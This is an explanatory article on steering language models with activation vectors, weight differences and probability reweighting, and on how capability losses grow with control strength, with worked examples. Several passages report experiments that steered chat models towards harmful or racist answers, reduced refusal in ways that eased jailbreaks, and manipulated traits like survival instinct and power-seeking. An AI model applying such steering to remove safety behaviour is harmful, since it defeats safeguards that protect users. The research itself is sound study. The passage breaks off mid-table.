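# Combining several behavioural controls in one language model without retraining, and what control strength costs in capability

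## Controlling a finished model: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it once, at great expense, to produce a fixed set of numbers called weights. An operator can still change the model's behaviour afterwards by putting instructions in the prompt or training it further on new examples. Other methods intervene in the computation while the model runs, or add ready-made changes to its weights. Each such intervention is a control, and the property of the output that it raises or lowers is an attribute, such as formality, caution or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that most experiments apply one control at a time. However, people who deploy models tend to want several attributes together.

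A health service might run an assistant that must be both cautious and concise, and a user might ask it whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. A cautious answer would mention the possible interaction, ask about other conditions and send the user to a pharmacist, while a concise answer would take two sentences. Either behaviour is easy enough to get alone, but caution tends to add sentences, so pushing the model towards caution may well make it less concise.

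These controls require access to a model's internals, or at least to its output probabilities, so researchers test them on models with public weights. Most of those models have between 2 and 70 billion weights, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a model that appears often in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda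 and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. If x⁰ is the token's starting vector, and aˡ and fˡ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer l add, then the stream after the last layer L is

xᴸ = x⁰ + Σ (aˡ + fˡ), summed over all layers l.

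A final matrix turns xᴸ into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the next-token probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain the whole computation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If the first word of the ibuprofen answer could only be "Yes", with a logit of 2, or "Check", with a logit of 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to the logit of "Check" would make the two equally likely. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

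An engineer can act on this computation in three places. They can add a vector to the residual stream at some layer, which changes the input to every later layer. They can reweight the token probabilities at the end, for example by favouring the tokens that a second, more cautious model would favour. Or they can change the weights before the run. To make the model more cautious, they can fine-tune a copy on cautious answers, subtract the original weights from the copy's, and store the difference. They can later add this difference to the original model's weights, together with a difference computed the same way for concision.

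### Making and applying a steering vector

The commonest control on activations is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. To make a vector for caution, one collects a few hundred questions with two answers, A and B, of which one is cautious and the other is not. The model processes each question twice, once followed by the letter of the cautious answer and once by the other letter, while a script records the residual stream h at that letter in a chosen layer. The two texts differ by a single token, so most of what has nothing to do with caution cancels in the subtraction. The average difference is the steering vector:

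v = mean(h with the attribute) − mean(h without it)

While the model writes its answer, the control adds this vector back at the chosen layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the strength. At α = 1, an h at the average of the incautious examples moves to the average of the cautious ones, and a negative α pushes h the other way. The letter format is optional. Subbiah and colleagues had the model write whole responses with and without a given style, and averaged h over all their tokens. This would suit an attribute like concision better than a single letter does.

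Some attributes respond much more than others. On held-out two-choice questions, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer matching each behaviour. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or changes), this probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1 and fell to 0.45 at α = −1. For sycophancy, it fell slightly at both α = 1 and α = −1.

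The effect of steering depends a good deal on the choice of layer. In the same experiments it was largest around layer 13 of the 7-billion-weight model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) repeated the search on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights and seven behaviours. Steering worked best between layers 11 and 16 of 32 in three of the models, and at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. A plausible explanation is that very early layers have not yet computed anything as abstract as caution, and by the late layers the model has already used it. Consistent with this, Panickssery and colleagues found that examples with and without a behaviour began to separate about a third of the way through the layers, and that a vector from layer 13 lost much of its effect when they added it from about layer 17 onwards.

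Two measures from geometry help in comparing the strength of controls. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of length. To calculate it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, add the results, and divide by both lengths. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors in exactly opposite directions. An engineer with one vector for caution and another for concision would want to know their cosine similarity before adding them, since a negative value means they partly cancel.

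Length is the reason why α means little by itself. When Subbiah and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, they used an α of 30 or 58 for Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the layer, and of 4 or 8 for Llama 3.1 8B at the same two layers. Those settings simply follow the typical length of the steering vectors in each model. Raj therefore reports relative strength as well:

η = (length of αv) / (typical length of the residual stream at that layer)

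A vector of length 5 with α = 2, added to a stream of length 50, gives η = 0.2. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, each block in current models rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it, so whatever a control adds reduces the share left for the original content. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream, the original content keeps about 98% of its size after rescaling at η = 0.2, but only 71% at η = 1. These figures ignore the learned adjustments that go with the rescaling. This shrinkage is probably one reason why strong steering damages unrelated abilities.

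A fixed α also applies the same push regardless of how much of the attribute the model already shows. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the main limitations of CAA. For example, a control that increases caution pushes just as hard on a question about chest pain, which the model may already answer very cautiously, as on one about vitamins.

Raj tested whether the direction of the CAA vectors matters or whether any disturbance of the same size would change the behaviour. The test used random directions, scaled to change next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the unsteered model gives two tokens 50% each and the steered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence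 is 0.02; at 90% and 10% it is 0.51. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random directions barely changed it, so the averaged examples do carry information about the behaviour.

### What "without retraining" means

Combining attributes "without retraining" means combining them without gradient training of the model's own weights, that is, without gradually adjusting those weights using examples. Three quite different procedures meet this condition.

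A training-free method such as CAA needs only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model. Another option is to freeze the model and train a small component beside it, such as a better steering direction or a gate that sets the steering strength at each token. A third is to add weight changes that were trained earlier, one attribute at a time, to the model's weights. This alters the weights but requires no further training for the combination.

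*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 23 methods, classifies them in a similar way. It separates steering methods that need no optimisation from those that learn their intervention, and both from hypernetworks, auxiliary networks that produce an intervention from a written description of the target. For comparison, it includes two methods that update parameters, full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a compact weight change instead of the full set of weights. Training a LoRA on answers that are both cautious and concise does not meet the condition, but adding together two LoRA changes trained earlier, one for each attribute, does.

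For a single attribute, making a vector takes only modestly less computing time than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. Vectors could save much more when an operator wants to combine attributes. Ten attributes that can each be switched on or off give 1,024 possible settings, and ten vectors would cover them all if their effects combined without interfering with each other.

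When the health service decides that its assistant should also be warm, the work required depends on which of the three procedures it uses. With a training-free formula, someone makes one new vector and keeps the old ones, but the strengths may need retuning. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector by generating answers at two layers and a range of strengths, then choosing the setting that produced the most of the attribute while the answers stayed coherent. They suspect that a strength shared by several vectors needs tuning again whenever the number of vectors grows. A training-free formula therefore still requires a search, with a batch of outputs to score at every step. A small trained component can stay as it is if it learned a single attribute, but it must be retrained if it learned how caution and concision go together. A hypernetwork is the exception, because it may need only a new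 description. With stored weight changes, someone has to train a new one for warmth, but can keep the existing ones and redo only the sum and its coefficients.

### How researchers score the result

Evaluating a control means measuring how strongly the attribute shows and what else got worse. For the first, most studies use a judge, a separate language model that reads each answer along with a scoring guide. The judge usually gives one score for trait expression and another for coherence, but studies define coherence differently. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had their judge score fluency, structure and grammar from 0 to 100. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the same scale for clarity and the absence of hallucination and confusion. A well-written answer that invents a drug interaction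 would score high under the first definition and low under the second, so the two studies' coherence scores cannot be compared directly.

Yang and colleagues use coarser scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the attribute, fluency and relevance to the question, and combine them with the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any score is zero, the combined score is zero, so a cautious but unreadable answer gets no credit.

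Two papers compare judges' ratings with human ratings. In *MetaSteer* (2026), a single human annotator and GPT-4o-mini rated the same 50 outputs, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a larger check, on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 99% of sentiment labels and 89% of formality labels, but on only 73% of fluency scores, and it was least reliable in the middle of the fluency scale. These samples are small, but they suggest that judges detect a moderate loss of quality less reliably than they detect the attribute being controlled, which would make controls seem less damaging to quality than they are.

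Some studies avoid the judge and read the probability of answer A or B directly. That is cheap and repeatable, and it can mislead in its own way. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) found in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* that a model under strong steering may give the same letter to nearly every question. With the matching answers split evenly between the letters, it then scores 0.5 and looks neutral when it has in fact stopped answering, so they threw out any setting in which one answer made up more than 95% of the total. Success on two-choice questions may not reach free text either. Raj's sycophancy vectors moved written answers in the expected order, while the hallucination vectors raised the judge's hallucination score whichever sign they had. (Raj did not check that judge against human ratings.)

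Perplexity can be calculated without a judge. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Raj measured how much worse steered models became at predicting a fixed sample of Wikipedia text. Herbster and colleagues measured how well the unsteered model predicted the steered model's text, and reported the average of −ln p, called cross-entropy. Neither method can distinguish a sentence that states a safe dose from one that states a dangerous dose if both are fluent. They also miss repetition, because a sentence that has already appeared twice is easy to predict. Herbster and colleagues had to count repeated sentences and phrases separately, and found that steering every token by the same amount made models repeat themselves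 heavily within and across the turns of a conversation. A test with one question and one answer would have missed the repetition across turns.

Researchers use standard benchmarks to measure abilities unrelated to the controlled behaviour. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve. ARC-Challenge tests school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions, and IFEval checks whether it follows explicit instructions about its output. In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the model writes open-ended answers and a judge rates or compares them.

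A benchmark measures only the ability it tests, and sometimes measures it poorly. Panickssery and colleagues cut each MMLU question down to two options, so guessing would score 0.5. They concluded that CAA does not significantly affect MMLU performance, with scores of 0.57 to 0.65 under steering and 0.63 without it, but a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the margin over guessing. Raj chose strengths that kept estimated losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within three percentage points, then tested the same steered models on GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.24 points lower on average. That test had only 64 questions, each worth about 1.6 points, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Multiple-choice tests also miss failures that build up over a long answer, such as the few steered Llama 3.1 runs in Raj's study that were still producing text when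 they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

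## How the strength of one control affects general capability

A steered model can keep its score on one test while its score on another falls. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) examines how fast such losses grow as a steering vector gets longer. It argues that while the vector is short, the wanted behaviour increases in proportion to the vector's length, but the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly falls only with the square of that length. Light steering should therefore change behaviour with little loss of capability, but the loss should grow quickly as steering gets stronger.

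### Why the gain is linear and the loss quadratic

Wolf and colleagues measure behaviour as B, the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, which ranges from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness as P, the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the behaviour. B₀ and P₀ are the values without steering. The control adds a vector of length 1, multiplied by a strength r, at each of several layers. The combined change these additions produce in the residual stream after the last layer is δ.

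The argument has three premises:

- The length of δ grows in proportion to r, so |δ| = λr for some constant λ.
- δ raises the logit of every wanted answer more than that of any unwanted answer, by at least Δ for each unit of its length.
- On an unrelated question, δ adds random amounts to the logits of the most likely answers, and the correct answer is no more likely to gain than a wrong one.

The linear gain follows from the first two. If the health assistant could begin its answer with a cautious word or a careless one, steering widens the gap between their logits by at least Δλr, which multiplies the odds of the cautious word by at least e^(Δλr). Converting odds into B gives

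B ≥ tanh(½Δλr + arctanh B₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to 1. (The theorem as printed leaves out the ½, but the proof ends with it.) Near r = 0 the bound is almost a straight line with slope ½Δλ(1 − B₀²). For a model that gives wanted and unwanted answers equally often, B₀ is 0 and the slope is at its steepest. If 99% of the answers are unwanted, B₀ is −0.98 and the slope is only 4% as steep, so a rare behaviour barely responds at first and picks up later. The bound approaches 1 as r grows, which means that a long enough vector would in principle secure the wanted answer to any prompt, including a hostile one.

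The quadratic loss comes from the third premise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model gives the correct one a probability of 80%, and steering shifts the gap between their logits by 0.5. On half of such questions the shift favours the correct answer and raises its probability to 86.8%, and on the other half it lowers it to 70.8%. The average is 78.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. Doubling the shift to 1 gives probabilities of 91.6% and 59.5%, and an average loss of 4.4 points. To a first approximation the gains and losses cancel, but a small loss remains because a model that is already mostly right has less room to improve than to get worse. Doubling the steering strength roughly quadruples this loss.

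The second theorem extends this to many wrong answers at once. If T is the number of likely answer tokens, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + ½s²r²))

Here s combines λ with the spread of the random shifts, and k is a number between 0 and 1; smaller values of k loosen the bound. The formula excludes cases where the correct answer gains on all its rivals or loses to all of them. The bound falls with r² for small r and approaches zero as 1/r² for large r. When the average includes the excluded cases, helpfulness on multiple-choice questions with N options falls to about 1/N, the score from guessing.

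If a control of strength r produces a gain of ar and a capability loss of br², in units that the operator values equally, the net benefit is ar − br². This is greatest where its slope, a − 2br, is zero, so the best strength is r = a/(2b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.04, the best strength is 2.5, where the operator gains 0.5 and loses 0.25. At a tenth of that strength, 0.25, the operator gains 0.05 and loses 0.0025. At twice the best strength, 5, the gain and loss are both 1, so the net benefit is zero. For an operator who cares twice as much about capability, b doubles and the best strength halves.

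### How well the premises hold

Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, and repeated the main measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the pretrained models away from harmful and racist answers, and steered the chat models, which had been trained to avoid such answers, towards them. On 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, B followed the predicted S-shaped curve and had risen from negative to positive by r = 2.5. With the same vectors, the probability of the correct answer to MMLU questions in law, genetics and computer science peaked near r = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on either side, approaching 25%. The loss was still moderate at r = 2.5. The chat version of Llama 2 also wrote correct code most often near r = 0.

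There is some evidence of the same pattern in a commercial model. Wolf and colleagues cite *Evaluating feature steering*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, which steered Claude 3 Sonnet on social biases and found similar trends in alignment and helpfulness. The study took its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Feature steering turns one or more features up or down.

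So the curves have about the right shape. The premises behind them are on less even ground.

The first one holds only for weak steering. In measurements by Wolf and colleagues, the distance the logits moved grew linearly with the steering strength r only while r was small.

The second premise is the hardest to check, because it concerns every pair of wanted and unwanted answers. Wolf and colleagues instead measured the average separation, on three harmful instructions for each model. They defined the "good" tokens as the 40 most likely with steering and the "bad" tokens as the 40 most likely without it, which guaranteed some separation. Even so, the measured values of Δλ were between 0.1 and 0.4, while the behaviour curves required 0.5 to 3. They attribute the gap to measuring over the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrow part of it. They also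 prove a version of the theorem that tolerates a few misplaced answers, if those answers are improbable and r stays below a limit.

For some attributes, the second premise is false, and steering produces no linear gain to offset the loss in capability. The Llama 2 13B vector, for example, lowered sycophancy whether it was added or subtracted, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect.

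The straight line also describes averages, not responses to individual instructions. In the tests on harmful instructions, the model always picked its most likely token, so its response to any one instruction flipped abruptly at some strength. B rose smoothly because a hundred instructions flipped at different strengths. An operator who tunes a control on a handful of prompts may see no change at first, then a sudden change as the strength increases.

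Direct measurements support the third premise better. Across the ten most likely answers to MMLU questions, the changes in logit relative to the correct answer were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to r. But a vector for racism has little to do with medical genetics, and an attribute that overlaps with the task could reduce performance more. A concision vector, for example, probably makes a model less likely to write out a long calculation. It would do so on nearly every maths problem, so the losses would not cancel and performance would fall linearly from the start. Refusal may be another such attribute. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak (trick into harmful answers) but also lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs with no apparent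 connection to refusal. The paper suggests that these features are entangled with general ability, though random noise from strong steering could have much the same effect.

The second theorem also gives only an upper bound on helpfulness, so actual helpfulness could fall faster than the bound does. The bound starts rather high, at 94% before any steering when P₀ = 0.8 and k = 0.25. The theorem therefore proves only that strong steering greatly reduces helpfulness. The claim that weak steering reduces it only slightly depends on the argument that gains and losses cancel, and on the experiments.

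### When activations leave the familiar region

In the quadratic law, damage is random noise that reaches the last layer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation instead. During training, a model's later layers receive only activations that the earlier layers produce, and these probably fill a small part of the available space, something like a thin curved sheet (a manifold). Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a short step stays close to the sheet, but a long one ends up in a region that the later layers received no activations from during training, and they decode it badly.

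To turn this into a formula, Xu and colleagues define D(m), the share of an activation's validity that survives at strength m. For positive m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

where m₊ is the strength at which the straight line meets the sheet again, L₊ sets how far one can go from there before trouble starts, and p₊ sets how steeply validity then falls. Negative strengths have three constants of their own. The two outcomes are

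preference = (am + c) · D(m) + d

utility = u · D(m) + w

Preference and utility are both log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. Preference compares a version of an answer that shows the attribute with a matched version that does not. Utility compares the chance that the model produces either of those two answers with the chance that it produces anything else. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data, and a is the rate at which the vector pushes in the desired direction.

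If m₊ is zero and m is small, D(m) is approximately 1 − pm²/L, so the quadratic loss reappears as a special case. The account differs at higher strengths. With p = 1, L = 16 and a = 1, validity is 0.94 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.2 at m = 8. The product m · D(m), which drives the behaviour, rises from 0.94 to 2 and then falls to 1.6. Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 would therefore weaken the attribute that the operator wanted to strengthen. With the tanh curve of Wolf and colleagues, more strength never reduces the behaviour.

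Several other predictions follow. The loss of utility should level off once validity is nearly gone. Pushing an attribute up may reduce utility more or less than pushing it down, since the sheet can curve differently on the two sides. Two vectors of the same length can also reduce utility by different amounts, because one that runs along the sheet stays valid for longer than one that cuts across it. Weight changes should produce the same curves, since they also add something to the activations.

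Xu and colleagues looked for these curves in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards narrow topics. They tried seven kinds of control, including difference-of-means vectors like CAA's, trained vectors, LoRA and direct changes to a single layer's weights. In all of them, preference rose linearly and then flattened out, while utility was highest near zero control strength, then declined and levelled off. The formulas fit the measurements closely, with R² (1 for a perfect fit) above 0.95 in most settings and 0.83 in the worst.

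This evidence is weaker than it seems. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, more than enough to fit a smooth curve with one bend on each side, and the fit estimates the distance from the sheet using the same curves that the distance is meant to explain. Other formulas might fit equally well. The utility measure only counts two reference answers, so a steered model that gives an equally good answer in different words scores as less useful. The similarity between vectors and weight changes does not depend on the formula and is probably the most solid finding here.

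Steering may reduce capability partly because the vectors are poorly aimed, and not only because they are applied strongly. Xu and colleagues trained vectors with an objective, called SPLIT, that rewards a gap between the wanted and unwanted answers while keeping both probable. On AxBench, a judge gives a score out of 2 that combines the concept, instruction-following and fluency. Gemma scored 0.50 without steering, 1.06 with a difference-of-means vector and 1.65 with a SPLIT vector. An earlier training method reached 1.56, so most of the improvement over difference-of-means came from training the vector rather than from the SPLIT objective.

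### Deciding on a maximum loss in advance

A developer who wants to ship a steered model but doesn't care about the exact shape of the curve could decide how many points of capability they are willing to lose and then steer as hard as that allows. Raj tested how well this works with CAA vectors for sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AIs. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), which makes 56 cases.

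In each case Raj picked the layer that changed behaviour most, without looking at capability, and then tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A strength was acceptable if it kept the loss in accuracy within a set limit (1, 3 or 5 points) on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. To be cautious, Raj judged the loss by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, rather than by the estimate itself. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest gain in behaviour, or left the model unsteered if no acceptable strength was useful. Raj then fixed the setting and tested behaviour and capability on new questions.

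The average behavioural gain was nearly the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Capability loss was less consistent between the two sets. When the allowed loss was 1 point, only 24 of the 56 cases had a usable strength. The behavioural gain held up on new questions in 23 of those 24, but only 9 stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 55 cases had a usable strength and 40 met both criteria on new questions. With a 5-point limit, 43 of the 56 met both.

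Much of the jump in survival from 9 in 24 at 1 point to 40 in 55 at 3 points is probably statistical, so it does not necessarily indicate a safe zone between the two. Each capability test had between about 1,200 and 1,500 questions. Suppose that steering changes the outcome on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the 95% interval still extends about 1 point in each direction, so whether the setting passes a 1-point budget depends on luck. Settings that passed the first round were luckier than average, and that luck does not carry over to new questions. Raj acknowledges that the low survival at 1 point may partly reflect the cautious test.

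The models also differed. At 3 points, 12 of Qwen2.5's 14 settings survived, but only 8 of Mistral's 14 did. At 1 point, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 settings surviving, while none of Llama 2's 3 settings did.

Raj compared the CAA vectors with three kinds of control direction: random directions of the same length, random directions matched for their effect on unrelated prompts, and vectors made from the same examples with the "with" and "without" labels shuffled. On average, all three kinds barely changed the behaviour, but the results were less consistent in individual settings. Across 109 settings in four models, the CAA vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of 20 control directions in 105 settings for directions of equal length, 92 for those with equal effect on unrelated prompts, and 79 for shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, it exceeded that threshold for shuffled labels in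 only 17 of 32 settings. A shuffled vector can still point partly along or against the real one by chance, which may explain why the shuffled vectors' effects were more scattered. Disrupting a model does not by itself produce the behaviour, so the damage and the benefit are at least partly separable.

The budget limits losses only on the capability used to set it. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average, and the rise closely tracked relative strength η (rank correlation 0.82). Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, a larger but less certain change. With only 64 questions, a single case would have to lose roughly 10 points for the loss to be clear, so the 42 cases whose confidence intervals included zero may still have lost accuracy. The average over all cases is more informative, but every case used the same questions,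 so anything odd about them would affect the whole average.

Raj also had the steered models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down but did not rise when steered up (2.51), and hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. These averages leave out the worst failures, because Raj removed the Llama 3.1 answers that never ended before sending the rest to the judge. The removed answers made up 7 of the 24 with refusal steered down and 5 of the 24 with hallucination steered up. Both settings had met the 3-point budget when Raj chose them.

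The vectors also had weaker effects on new topics. Sycophancy vectors were made from questions about either language-technology research or politics, then tested on the other topic. They shifted answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests. In the nine tests where the vector had a clear effect on its original topic, it typically kept a little under half of that effect on the new one. Hallucination vectors did better, and shifted TruthfulQA answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 tests.

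### Why some studies find almost no loss

The studies disagree considerably on how much a control reduces general capability. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) steered five models of 4 to 24 billion weights on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and concluded that the models kept their reasoning and knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, raising or lowering each trait changed MMLU accuracy by between −2.21 and +0.45 points and ARC-Challenge accuracy by between −6 and +2. The changes were mostly losses, averaging 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.2 on ARC-Challenge.

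Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *Mind the Performance Gap*, which tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses features to match a written request. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, accuracy fell from 66% to 46% and coherence from 4.62 to 2.24. In one with 70 billion, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% and coherence from 4.94 to 3.89. The researchers caution that they tried one steering method on one benchmark and one family of models, so the losses may come from the tool rather than from feature steering in general. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an earlier test of the same tool on models of the same two sizes, found coherence only about 0.6 points lower across 10 steering goals with 30 prompts each.

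| Study | Models | How strength was set | Change in benchmark accuracy | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B | Increased step by step from zero | Falls towards guessing | Coding falls in a similar way (Llama 2 chat) |
| Raj | Four of 7–8B | Largest gain within a 3-point budget | Within 3 points when selected | GSM8K −10.24 points, perplexity +6.63% |
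| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Highest with average fluency of at least 3.5 out of 5 | MMLU −2.21 to +0.45, ARC −6 to +2 | Fluency −1.3 to +0.7 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama 8B and 70B | Auto Steer | −20 and −14 points | Coherence −2.38 and −1.05 |

Much of this disagreement could arise because the studies tested different strengths along the same curve. If the loss is half a point times the square of the control's strength, a strength of 1 would lower the score by half a point, too little to detect with the 500 ARC questions that Bhandari and colleagues used. A strength of 6 would lower it by 18 points, which would be obvious. Bhandari and colleagues raised the strength only as far as fluency allowed, and Raj only as far as three benchmarks allowed. A study that limits strength this way will find small losses on the measures that set the limit and on anything closely related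 to them.

The strength values alone don't show where a study falls on the curve. Raj never went above 2. Bhandari and colleagues used values from 4 to 12, and their Llama 3 benchmark results come from the bottom of that range. *What Can We Actually Steer?* mentions work by Soo and colleagues in which capabilities survived at strengths below 50 and suffered above that. Without η or a similar measure, there is no way to tell which study applied the largest push.

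The choice of layers also affects capability. Wolf and colleagues added their bias vectors at 20 layers and their harmfulness vectors at nine, while Raj used one layer at a time. Bhandari and colleagues used two layers, one fixed for each trait and given 80% of the weight, and another chosen for each prompt. The same strength presumably reduces capability more when applied at 20 layers than at one. Raj's procedure may also overstate the capability loss from CAA a little, because it chose each layer only for its effect on behaviour. A neighbouring layer might give nearly the same behaviour with a smaller loss, but the experiment did not search for one.

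Papers can also disagree because they use different benchmarks. In Raj's tests, MMLU was often the first benchmark to exceed the budget in Llama 3.1, but in the other three models it was frequently HellaSwag. Two papers testing the same vectors could therefore reach different conclusions if one reported only MMLU and the other only HellaSwag. General benchmarks can also miss the damage entirely. According to *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests left its general abilities intact but made it much easier to jailbreak.

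The largest difference is probably between multiple-choice and free-text tasks. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one, so a model whose confidence in the right answer drops from 90% to 60% still answers correctly. In free text, small errors can add up. If a maths problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves 92% of such problems. At 98% per step it solves 85%, so a loss of 1 point per step lowers the final score by 7 points. This may partly explain why GSM8K fell so much further than the benchmarks that Raj protected.

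When Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards low conscientiousness, its MMLU score fell by less than a point and its ARC score did not change, but the fluency of its written answers dropped from 4.7 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that drop may come from the trait itself rather than lost capability, since a judge might mark down a careless character's careless writing, and multiple-choice scores can't be used to separate the two effects.

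## Combining controls in the next-token probabilities

Every control eventually changes the next-token probabilities, wherever in the model it acts. A direct way to combine several controls is therefore to multiply those probabilities by one factor for each attribute. Researchers developed the main methods between 2021 and 2024 and tested them mostly on GPT-2 and Llama 2. The scores from those tests are outdated, but the formulas apply to any model whose probabilities an operator can read.

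### One factor for each attribute

Let x be a text, a the event that it is positive in tone, and b the event that it is formal. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | a, b) = p(x) · p(a, b | x) / p(a, b)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result. If a and b are independent given the text, p(a, b | x) splits into two factors:

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) · p(b | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns them into probabilities. The language model supplies p(x), and each of the other factors can come from its own classifier. Computer scientists call this a product of experts.

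Independence given the text means that once someone has read x, learning that it is formal gives them no further information about whether it is positive. This is a mild condition for a finished text, because the text itself more or less determines both attributes.

Independence is a much stronger condition when x is unfinished. The factor p(a | x) is then a probability over all the ways the text might continue, and two attributes can be positively or negatively correlated across those continuations. Suppose that half of the ibuprofen answers beginning with "Check" are cautious and half are concise, but only 5% are both. Of those beginning with "Yes", 40% are cautious, 40% are concise and 30% are both. The product is higher for "Check" (0.25) than for "Yes" (0.16), even though "Yes" is six times as likely to lead to an answer with both attributes. *MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023)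 assumes that tone and topic are independent, while noting that world news is often negative.

Exponents on the factors act as strengths:

p(x) · p(a | x)^α · p(b | x)^β

In logarithms this is a weighted sum, log p(x) + α log p(a | x) + β log p(b | x). An exponent of 0 switches an attribute off, and an exponent of 1 follows Bayes' rule. An exponent of 3 counts the same evidence three times, as if three independent classifiers had given the same score, so the result is no longer the probability of x given the attributes.

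The table applies the formula to three possible next tokens.

| Token | Base probability | Positivity | Formality | Result with weights of 1 | Result with weights of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
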